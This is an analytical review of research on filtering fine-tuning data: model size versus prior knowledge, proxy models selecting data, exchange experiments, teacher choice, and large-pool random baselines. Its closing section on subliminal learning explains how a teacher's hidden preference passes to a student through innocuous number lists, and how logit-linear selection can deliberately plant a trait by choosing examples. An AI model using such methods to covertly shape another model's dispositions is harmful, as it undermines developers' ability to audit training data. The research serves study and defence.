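The fairest comparison is between the two DeepSeek models trained with LoRA, since both used 3,000 examples for five passes at fairly similar learning rates. The 14-billion-parameter model gained more on three of the four tasks, and its average gain was 8.7 points against the smaller model's 7.7. On GSM8K, however, the smaller model was stronger. It scored 37.9% before training, against 34.5% for the larger model, and led by nearly 14 points after ordinary SFT. The larger model's bigger gain on that task therefore can't be explained by greater strength.

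A one-point difference in average gain could easily be chance. Comparing two gains involves four training runs. If the accuracy of each run has a standard deviation of about 3 points, as the threshold test on the smallest DeepSeek model suggested, the difference between two gains on one task has a standard deviation of about 6. Averaging over four tasks halves that to 3. This estimate comes from one model and one task, and scores close to zero should vary less, but a one-point effect of model size would probably still be hard to distinguish from chance.

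### Points, errors and odds

Subtracting percentages is also a questionable way to compare models that start from very different scores. A model at 95% can gain no more than 5 points, however good the filter. One alternative is the share of remaining errors that the filter removes:

errors removed = (accuracy with filter − accuracy without) / (100 − accuracy without)

Another measure is the change in log odds, ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is accuracy as a fraction. The next table shows all three measures for GSM8K.

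| Model | Ordinary SFT | XTF | Points gained | Errors removed | Rise in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, full | 4.3 | 8.7 | 4.4 | 4.6% | 0.75 |
| Llama 3B, full | 25.8 | 40.5 | 14.7 | 19.8% | 0.67 |
| Llama 8B, full | 54.0 | 58.7 | 4.7 | 10.2% | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, full | 42.9 | 56.2 | 13.3 | 23.3% | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek 7B, full | 63.0 | 69.3 | 6.3 | 17.0% | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek 7B, LoRA | 61.3 | 71.8 | 10.5 | 27.1% | 0.47 |
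| DeepSeek 14B, LoRA | 47.6 | 60.3 | 12.7 | 24.2% | 0.51 |

Llama 3B gained the most points, DeepSeek 7B with LoRA removed the largest share of its errors, and Llama 1B gained the most in log odds. Gains don't rise steadily with model size on any of these measures. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between two models. With LoRA, DeepSeek 14B gained more points on GSM8K than DeepSeek 7B but removed a smaller share of its errors. On MATH-500 it gained fewer points (5.1 against 7.8) but removed a larger share of its errors (18.3% against 15.5%).

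None of these measures is enough on its own. The share of errors removed accounts for ceilings, but it makes a weak model look unresponsive. For example, Llama 1B doubled its accuracy while removing fewer than 5% of its errors. Log odds treat both ends of the scale alike, but a few lucky answers can change them a lot when accuracy is near zero. Multiple-choice tests complicate the comparison further because guessing alone earns a score well above zero. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by rescaling scores from different tests to a common range before averaging them.

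Another approach is to measure the benefit of filtering in computation. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports how many times more computation a model needs to reach the same accuracy on unfiltered data. For its filter, the average was 4.7 times, but it was 10.4 for ARC-Easy (school science questions) and only 1.8 for Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). In fine-tuning, the equivalent would be the number of unfiltered examples a model needs to match its filtered score. This measure has no ceiling, but it requires many training runs per model.

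### Larger models with the same data

Li and colleagues provide cleaner evidence because they kept the data fixed and varied the size of the base model. They fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models on about 140,000 examples of general instructions, once with NLL and once with their −p loss, which relies on the model's prior by giving unlikely tokens less weight. At each size, a language-model judge compared the two versions' answers head to head, which also avoids ceiling effects.

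| Base model | Win rate of −p over NLL | Learning rate | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.0% | 0.00005 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.6% | 0.000002 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.5% | 0.000001 | 2 |

These win rates are corrected for judges' preference for long answers, but the uncorrected rates are almost the same. Trusting the prior hurts the smallest model and helps the largest.

The weak point is the learning rate, which is 50 times lower for the largest model than for the smallest. A model trained at a lower rate stays closer to where it started, and that might change which loss works better. Li and colleagues tried eight learning rates with one model in each of their settings and saw no notable change over a range wider than the one in the table. This makes the learning rate a less likely explanation, but a check on one model per setting can't rule out an effect that differs by model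 size.

In mathematics, the advantage of −p over NLL widened with model size across four Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The learning rate fell only fivefold here, so it is a less plausible explanation for the trend. The sharper sampling that −p encourages could still explain part of it, because sharper sampling helps more when a model's top choice is right, and a larger model's top choice should be right more often.

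Both sweeps test down-weighting rather than removal, since −p keeps every example and gives every token some weight. They don't support XTF's masking of tokens the model already predicts. −p and NLL barely differ on near-certain tokens, so the growing advantage must come from tokens to which the model assigns lower probability.

### Curated examples and different base models

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares a weaker and a stronger base model using a very small dataset. Ye, Huang and colleagues proposed that a few hundred carefully chosen solutions can draw out advanced mathematical reasoning if pretraining has already supplied the knowledge. They note that Llama 2 was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, while Llama 3 was trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical material alone.

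They started with tens of millions of problems and removed those that existing models could solve too easily, which left 817. They then fine-tuned an older and a newer Qwen model on the same 817 solutions. Both models have the same architecture and 32 billion parameters, but the newer one had better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
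| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before training | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct after training | 57.1 | 94.8 |
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat after training | 10.0 | 60.4 |

Much of the gap on MATH-500 existed before training on the curated data, since the newer model started 19 points above the older one's final score. AIME, a hard math competition for school students, is more informative. The newer model gained 40.6 points on it, while the older one can't have gained more than 10, even if it started at zero. So the same data helped the model with better pretraining far more, at least on hard problems.

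This isn't yet evidence that the stronger model gained more from filtering. Such evidence would require training both models on unfiltered solutions too, and Ye and colleagues did this only for the newer one. Its AIME score fell to 6.5% after training on 100,000 random NuminaMath solutions. Those solutions also differed from the curated ones in style and authorship, so selection explains only part of the difference. A smaller Qwen2.5 model also helped choose the 817 problems, and the newer model and its variants wrote some of the candidate solutions. The data may have suited that generation of models better for this reason alone.

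Two other studies of filtering whole examples disagree on whether newer models gain more. In *RICo* (2025), which scores examples by how much they help a model when placed in its prompt, selected data beat the full dataset by 5.42 points for Llama-3.1-8B but by only 0.65 for the older Llama-2-7B. However, the newer model trained on 15% of the data and the older one on 5%, so the two gains aren't directly comparable. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), the gain in winning score over the full Alpaca-GPT4 dataset was 21.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 26.1% for Mistral, so the more recent model gained slightly less.

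Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, compared two model sizes from one generation, Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their filter trains five sets of LoRA matrices on GPT-2 and measures the gradient from each example after one pass and after two. It favours examples whose gradient shrinks a lot and whose later gradient is similar in all five sets. They trained each Llama-2 model on the selected data, and two language models compared its answers with those of the same model trained on all the data. A score of 1.10 means that wins exceeded losses by 10% of all comparisons. These are the results for full training.

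| Dataset and share used | 7B, selected | 7B, random | 13B, selected | 13B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 10% | 1.16 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| Alpaca, 15% | 1.12 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 0.94 |
| Alpaca-GPT4, 10% | 1.06 | 0.97 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Alpaca-GPT4, 15% | 1.05 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.97 |

The selected data led random data by about 0.13 on average at both sizes. With 298 prompts per score, individual differences of 0.05 could be due to chance, so a small effect of model size might have gone unnoticed. The range of sizes is also narrow. GPT-2 selected the data, so neither Llama model's own knowledge affected the selection. The result therefore doesn't show whether a filter that used the Llama models would have helped the larger one more.

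### Size or knowledge of the topic?

Yang and colleagues' argument is about how much the model knows about the data, and size is only a stand-in for that. Li and colleagues' mathematics results separate size from knowledge, because only some of their models were specialised in mathematics. The table gives average scores on five tests.

| Base model | Maths specialist? | Training tokens with p above 0.55 | NLL | −p | Gain |
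|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 72.8% | 6.5 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Yes | 76.7% | 11.1 | 19.1 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Yes | 80.6% | 17.0 | 32.8 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Yes | 81.2% | 22.7 | 36.5 | 13.8 |

The smallest model gained almost four times as many points as the largest. It also gained more when measured by errors removed or by log odds, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the result. A model's knowledge of mathematics predicts these gains much better than its number of parameters does.

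A developer can estimate that knowledge by running the base model over the training data, but the choice of summary statistic matters. All four models gave the training tokens an average probability between 0.76 and 0.81, which hardly separates them. Ranking the models by the share of tokens with a probability above 0.55 gives nearly the same order as ranking them by their gains from filtering. This could be a coincidence, since there are only four models from three families.

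When the topic is new, a larger model can lose even more from trusting the prior. No model solved the puzzles made of keyboard characters after training with −p, whereas training with NLL brought Qwen2.5-1.5B to only 0.6% but Qwen2.5-7B to 35.2%. The larger model lost more with −p because it could learn more. A hospital that fine-tunes a very large model on its new drug protocol would face the same risk.

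### Large models and unfiltered pretraining data

The strongest evidence against larger models needing more filtering comes from pretraining. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that models with 4.2 billion parameters improved when trained on only the quarter of web text with the lowest perplexity, as measured by a model trained on Wikipedia. Removing near-duplicates didn't help, and the researchers recommended filtering only noisy datasets.

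Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that with enough computation, filtering stops helping even on raw web text, which is about as noisy as training data gets. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, and applied five standard filters that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They then trained models of different sizes from scratch, often for many passes over the data, and measured the models' loss on three cleaner datasets.

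A 15-million-parameter model trained on the unfiltered text still did worse than models trained on four of the five filtered sets after 100 billion tokens of training. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the unfiltered text eventually beat those trained on any of the filtered sets, and larger models did so sooner. This is partly because strict filters leave very little text. Mohri and colleagues therefore made the strictest filtered set about seven times larger, but models trained on it still did worse than those trained on the unfiltered text when the models were large enough and trained for long enough.

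For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text beat a standard filter only after about one pass over 670 million tokens, about three passes over 2 billion, and about ten over 10 billion. If this trend continued to 240 trillion tokens of web text, unfiltered text would need roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations to beat the filter, about 2,000 times the researchers' estimate for the largest pretraining runs. The researchers expect filtering to remain important wherever computation is the limiting factor.

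They also added deliberate junk. Large models lost little from random strings of letters and actually benefited from extra documents whose words had been shuffled, since "France" and "Paris" still appeared together. To explain this, the researchers use a simple linear model that can store r patterns. If the patterns in the data have strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest, the lowest error it can reach is

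σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + unavoidable noise

Suppose three useful patterns have squared strengths of 9, 4 and 1, and a junk pattern has a squared strength of 6. A model with room for three patterns stores the three strongest, so the junk pattern takes the place of the weakest useful one. The junk does no harm in a model with room for four, because that model stores every pattern.

### Why short fine-tuning may be different

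That explanation depends on the model being able to identify junk from the input, so that it can learn to predict junk after junk and sensible text after sensible text. Mohri and colleagues found that the benefit of shuffled documents disappeared for the first token of a document, where the model has no evidence of whether the rest is shuffled. Similarly, a bad response in a fine-tuning dataset often follows an ordinary prompt, so the model can't keep the bad responses separate and may produce them when a user asks something similar.

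Fine-tuning also usually involves far less training than pretraining. Yang and colleagues made between three and five passes over a few thousand examples, and Li and colleagues made one pass over larger sets. In pretraining, filters did best when training was short, so if filtering helped in brief fine-tuning runs, that wouldn't contradict the pretraining results. Some developers fine-tune on millions of examples, and there the advantage of filtering may shrink. Ivison and colleagues found that most selection methods didn't improve when choosing from a larger pool, although two did.

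Pretraining and fine-tuning also differ in what filtering discards. A poorly written web page may contain a fact that appears nowhere else in the pretraining data. Fine-tuning is more like pretraining when the goal is to add facts, as with the hospital's protocol, and a strict filter could then do real damage.

Wrong answers are an exception even in pretraining. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model which reads often enough that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it, whatever its size. They model the benefit of a filter on a question with one right answer as

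benefit = −ln(P + (1 − P) × R)

where P is the share of relevant training examples that give the right answer, and R is the share of wrong examples the filter keeps divided by the share of right ones it keeps. Suppose a filter keeps 20% of the wrong examples and 80% of the right ones, so R is 0.25. If 95% of the examples are right, the benefit is only 0.04. If 60% are right, it is 0.36. A filter with R above 1 does harm.

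In a small sample of web pages on subjects such as astronomy and genetics, pages supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one, which helps explain why filtering adds so little there. Some fine-tuning datasets contain a much higher share of errors. For example, 62% of the sampled database queries needed correcting.

The formula describes a model that learns only from the dataset, but it suggests how prior knowledge might change the result. A base model that already knows the right answer resembles one that has seen extra correct examples. Its P is higher, so it should gain less than a weaker model from removing wrong answers. For this kind of noise, the prediction is the opposite of Yang and colleagues' claim, though it depends on a training loss that lets the model keep what it knows.

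## Can a different model choose the data?

If noise depends on the model, data chosen by one model should suit another less well. Developers often assume otherwise and let a proxy model, usually much smaller, choose the data, because scoring every example with the model they plan to train is slow. The best-known success of this approach is the strongest evidence against the view that noise depends on the model, although some results from the same work support that view.

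### GPT-2 as a filter for Llama 2

*Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to choose instruction data for Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The paper computed each example's IFD score with GPT-2, which compares how well the model predicts the response with and without the prompt, and kept the examples with the highest scores below 1. It also scored the data with Llama-2-7B to see how far the two models agreed.

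| Dataset | Rank correlation of IFD scores | Shared picks in top 5% | Shared in top 10% | Shared in top 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.68 | 28% | 41% | 49% |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 0.79 | 24% | 40% | 51% |
| WizardLM | 0.80 | 42% | 54% | 61% |

Identical rankings would have a correlation of 1 and unrelated ones would be near 0, so GPT-2's ranking of the examples was similar to that of a model over 50 times its size.

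The researchers also trained both Llama-2 models on the 5%, 10% or 15% of Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT4 that GPT-2 selected, and GPT-4 compared their answers with those of models trained on the full datasets. The models trained on selected data won more often than they lost in all 12 cases, by 7% to 19% of comparisons on Alpaca and 1% to 8% on Alpaca-GPT4. Human judges also preferred the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5% of Alpaca, which won 50 comparisons and lost 32. The same size of model trained on 5% of Alpaca-GPT4 nearly tied, with 49 wins and 46 losses. GPT-2 scored Alpaca in 8 minutes, while Llama-2-7B took 161 minutes.

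GPT-2 has remained a usable proxy for Llama-2. In 2026, Yuan and colleagues ran their gradient-based filter on GPT-2 and reported that the data it selected matched or beat random and *Superfiltering* subsets in 19 of 24 comparisons.

### Different picks and unequal gains

The overlap figures also support the opposite reading, that GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B select largely different data. In the top 5% of Alpaca, the two models shared 28% of their picks. That is more than the roughly 5% expected from unrelated rankings, but Llama-2-7B would still have left out 72% of the examples GPT-2 chose.

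This overlap is lower than expected from the correlation. If the scores followed a joint normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.68, the models would share about 38% of the top 5%. On Alpaca-GPT4, the same calculation gives 49%, about twice the actual 24%. The models therefore agree less about the highest-scoring examples than about the dataset as a whole, and a strict filter keeps only those examples.

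Largely different subsets both beat the full dataset, so a filter doesn't have to find one particular 5%. But the roughly 730 examples that both models chose may have supplied much of the gain, since other researchers have had good results with only 1,000 examples. Training separate copies of a model on the shared examples, those only GPT-2 chose and those only Llama-2-7B chose would test this.

The two subsets didn't do equally well either. The next table shows how Llama-2-7B performed after training on Alpaca examples chosen by different models. A score above 1 means it won more comparisons than it lost against the version trained on all the data.

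| Chosen by | 5% of data | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 1.06 | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.29 |

Llama-2-7B did best when trained on data it had selected itself. In direct comparisons, training on this data also beat training on GPT-2's selections at all three sizes, by 7% to 24% of comparisons. Li and colleagues attribute this to the match between the model that selected the data and the model trained on it.

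However, Llama-2-7B is also the strongest model in the table, and it might choose better data for any model. The two mid-sized models did no better than GPT-2, which counts slightly against that explanation, but both are much weaker than Llama-2-7B. Since only one model was trained on all these subsets, the experiment can't show whether Llama-2-7B's choices worked better because it matched the model being trained or because it is better at choosing data in general.

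### The exchange experiment

An exchange experiment, the direct test proposed earlier, can separate them. In it, models A and B each train on their own picks and on the other's. Let S(A, b) be A's score after training on B's picks. The benefit of matching is the interaction

[S(A, a) − S(A, b)] + [S(B, b) − S(B, a)]

If A chooses better data for every model, the two brackets tend to cancel. If each model does better on the data it chose itself, both brackets are positive.

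Ivison and colleagues ran this experiment with eight Qwen, Llama and OLMo models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used each model to select examples from the same pool of 100,000, then trained every model on every selection. Their filter, RDS+, averages a model's internal states over each example, with more weight on later tokens. It picks the examples whose averages are most similar to those of sample questions from the target tasks. The table shows average test scores for two pairs of models.

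| Pair | Trained model | On its own picks | On the other's picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Llama 2 7B | 45.1 | 42.4 |
| First | Llama 2 13B | 54.4 | 57.0 |
| Second | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 56.5 | 53.0 |
| Second | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8 | 65.8 |

In the first pair, both models did better on the smaller model's picks, and the interaction was only 0.1. In the second pair, each model did better on its own picks, and the interaction was 5.5.

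The first pair is more typical. Across all eight models, the average score was 62.6 on a model's own picks and 61.9 on other models' picks. Qwen scored 3.9 points higher on its own picks, and without its scores the gap shrinks to 0.2. Qwen was the only model that did best on its own picks, and chance alone would produce about one such model in eight. Ivison and colleagues conclude that using the same model for selection and training is "not crucial" for RDS+.

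Qwen's result may still be real. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Llama3-8B's average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9 across five random draws from one pool. If single runs vary that much here too, an interaction has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so an interaction of 5.5 would be unlikely to arise by chance. But every interaction involving Qwen depends on the same training run, which would need repeating.

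RDS+ is also a poor filter for testing whether noise depends on the base model, because it selects examples by their similarity to the target task, regardless of whether the model has already learned their content. It could select the same medical examples with two different models, even if different examples were new to each.

A decisive test would compare two models with different knowledge, using a score that depends on that knowledge, such as whether the model can already answer the question. If one model were trained on medicine and the other on law, a list of facts unknown to the first would almost certainly be a poor guide for the second. It is unclear how much this would matter for ordinary instruction data, where the models' knowledge overlaps far more.

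### Training data across model sizes

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether datasets that suit a small model also suit a large one. They pretrained models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets and measured their loss on six test sets. The training datasets that gave the largest models low losses generally did the same for models with 57 million parameters, which were trained with 175 times less computation. This held even on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing. The 40-million-parameter models were less reliable, especially on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests.

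Choosing individual examples required a larger proxy. Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies with 125 to 760 million parameters to choose pretraining data for the largest model. Each proxy chose data that beat random data, but the benefit began to shrink when the proxy's training computation fell to about a quarter of the large model's.

These results suggest that model size alone changes a dataset's value only modestly. They are weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because the models started from scratch and had no prior knowledge for the data to repeat or contradict. A dataset's value could differ more between two base models trained on different text than between a small and a large model trained on the same text.

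In fine-tuning experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared GRAPE, which keeps the response the base model finds most probable, with S2L. S2L records how the loss on each example changes while a reference model trains, groups examples with similar curves and samples equally from each group. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the reference was a smaller model from the same family, and S2L scored 1.1 and 1.4 points below random selection. Mistral-7B had no smaller model in its family, so it served as its own reference, and S2L scored 1.5 points above random selection. One would expect this pattern if using a different model to choose the data loses useful information, but with so few models it could easily be chance.

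### Matching the teacher to the student

Another model can also influence the data by writing the responses. If what counts as noise depends on the student, the best teacher should differ between students. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, discussed earlier, found that long solutions or solutions from a large model helped some models but hurt small ones.

Zhang and colleagues' main experiment on GRAPE contains a similar reversal. The next table compares the original responses with those from Llama-3.1-405B, their strongest teacher. It averages seven code and mathematics scores and leaves out TheoremQA because of the apparent copying error in Qwen's results.

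| Student | Original responses | Llama-3.1-405B's responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.5 | 44.5 | +3.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.8 | 37.1 | +0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.5 | 20.7 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.4 | 45.9 | −8.5 |

Llama-3.1-8B learned more from the stronger teacher, while Qwen learned much more from the original responses. The two datasets rank in opposite order for the two students, as the relative view predicts. The difference between the students is 11.5 points, far larger than the typical effect of matching in the RDS+ experiment.

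The teacher's effect also depended on the subject. With the stronger teacher, Qwen improved by 2 to 4 points on each of the three code tests but lost up to 24 points on the mathematics tests.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on responses from each of several teachers and measured how often a judge preferred Mistral's answers to a reference model's, after correcting for length. The rate was 26.9% with Gemma-9B as the teacher and 16.3% with Llama-3.1-405B, a model 45 times larger. The strongest model is therefore not always the best teacher, but a test with one student can't show whether the best teacher depends on the student.

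These comparisons are between whole sets of responses from different teachers. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the responses GRAPE chose for one student would also suit another.

### Random selection from large pools

Swapping selected data between two models is informative only if each model's filter beats random selection for that model. If both filters do no better than chance, their selections will transfer with little or no loss, because one random subset is about as good as another.

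Many filters fail this requirement on large pools. Ivison and colleagues used several methods to choose 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, first from a pool of 200,000 and then from 5.8 million. They trained Llama 2 7B on each selection and got these average scores.

| Method | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
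| Mid-range perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Too expensive to run |
| Similarity under GTR, a separate text-embedding model | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

IFD and the two perplexity rules did worse than random choice on both pools, and worse still on the larger one. Choosing 10,000 examples takes the top 5% of the small pool but less than 0.2% of the large one, so a rule that favours extreme scores has many more outliers to pick from in the large pool. Proxy models may also agree less when the selected share is this small, since GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B shared fewer picks as selection became stricter.

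Both methods that improved with the larger pool compare examples with the target task. One of them, GTR, doesn't use the model to be trained. Information about the task seems to matter more here than information about the model.

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* compared six filters with five random draws of 10,000 examples. It trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B on data from two pools, OpenHermes with a million examples and WildChat with about 440,000. None of the filters was significantly better than random selection, and some were much worse. For example, Qwen scored 54.0 when trained on the highest-loss examples from OpenHermes, compared with 57.0 for its worst random draw. But the test of LESS was unfair, because the researchers gave it a random sample of the pool as its target instead of examples from a specific task.

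The same study found that a simple rule helped one model and not the other. The researchers grouped similar examples and favoured the longest in each group. Llama3-8B scored 56.2 when trained on examples chosen this way from OpenHermes and 55.5 with those from WildChat, compared with averages of 53.0 and 53.4 for random selection. Qwen2-7B scored 58.2 and 58.6, compared with 58.1 and 59.2. The researchers suggest that weaker base models gain most from long examples. A filter that scores examples the same way for every model can therefore still affect models differently.

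The problem extends to models that process images. *An Embarrassingly Simple Data Selection Strategy for Million-Scale Multi-Modal Instruction-Tuning* (2025) reports that earlier methods did no better than random selection when keeping 5%, 10% or 30% of a pool of 2.6 million examples. Its own method, which evaluates each example directly without using a model's internal states, beat random selection.

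### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) described and named subliminal learning, an extreme case of data whose effect depends on the model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A researcher tells a teacher model that it loves cats, then asks it to continue lists of random numbers. Software discards any output that contains anything but numbers. After fine-tuning on the remaining lists, a student model may now name the cat as its favourite animal.

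Cloud and colleagues found this effect with number lists when the teacher and student shared a base model, but not when they had started from different random parameters. Their explanation is that when a student starts from the same parameters as its teacher, training it to imitate the teacher's outputs on any subject moves its parameters toward the teacher's.

Later work found that a shared base model isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small models whose starting parameters and pretraining data they could vary separately. They counted how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column shows the typical rise in that probability among those students.

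| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The preference can pass between unrelated models, but much more weakly, and in larger models it may not pass at all. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

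The advantage of a shared base model largely disappears when the student learns from the teacher's full set of token probabilities instead of the numbers the teacher writes. Tang and colleagues found that, with full probabilities, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

Whether a dataset is harmless can also depend on how the developer trains the model. Nief and colleagues found no transfer with full fine-tuning and concluded that the effect was an artefact of LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. On about 26,000 number lists, a student trained with the smallest possible LoRA matrices named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned one. With far more data, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference.

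A filter that reads each list for meaning can't catch this, because the lists contain only numbers. Perplexity is unlikely to help either, since each list looks ordinary by itself. Comparing whole datasets might help. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia models, though only 5% to 36% in OLMo. An unusual mix of numbers could therefore be a warning sign, if the developer knew what the teacher's normal output looked like. Nief and colleagues cite an earlier finding that masking the tokens on which teacher and student make different predictions removes the effect, but finding those tokens requires access to the teacher.

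A model can also pass on a preference merely by choosing examples. Feng and colleagues describe a method called logit-linear selection, which starts with an existing dataset where each prompt p has a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. The researcher writes an instruction s, such as "You love owls", and scores each pair by how much s increases the choosing model's preference for r⁺:

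w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

Here π is the probability the choosing model gives to a response. Training on the highest-scoring pairs can give the student the preference, even though the choosing model wrote none of the text. Tang and colleagues note that this can work even between model families. The method deliberately looks for such pairs, so its success doesn't show that an ordinary quality filter would pass on a proxy model's preferences by accident. But inspecting the chosen examples one at a time would be a poor way to rule out accidental transfer.
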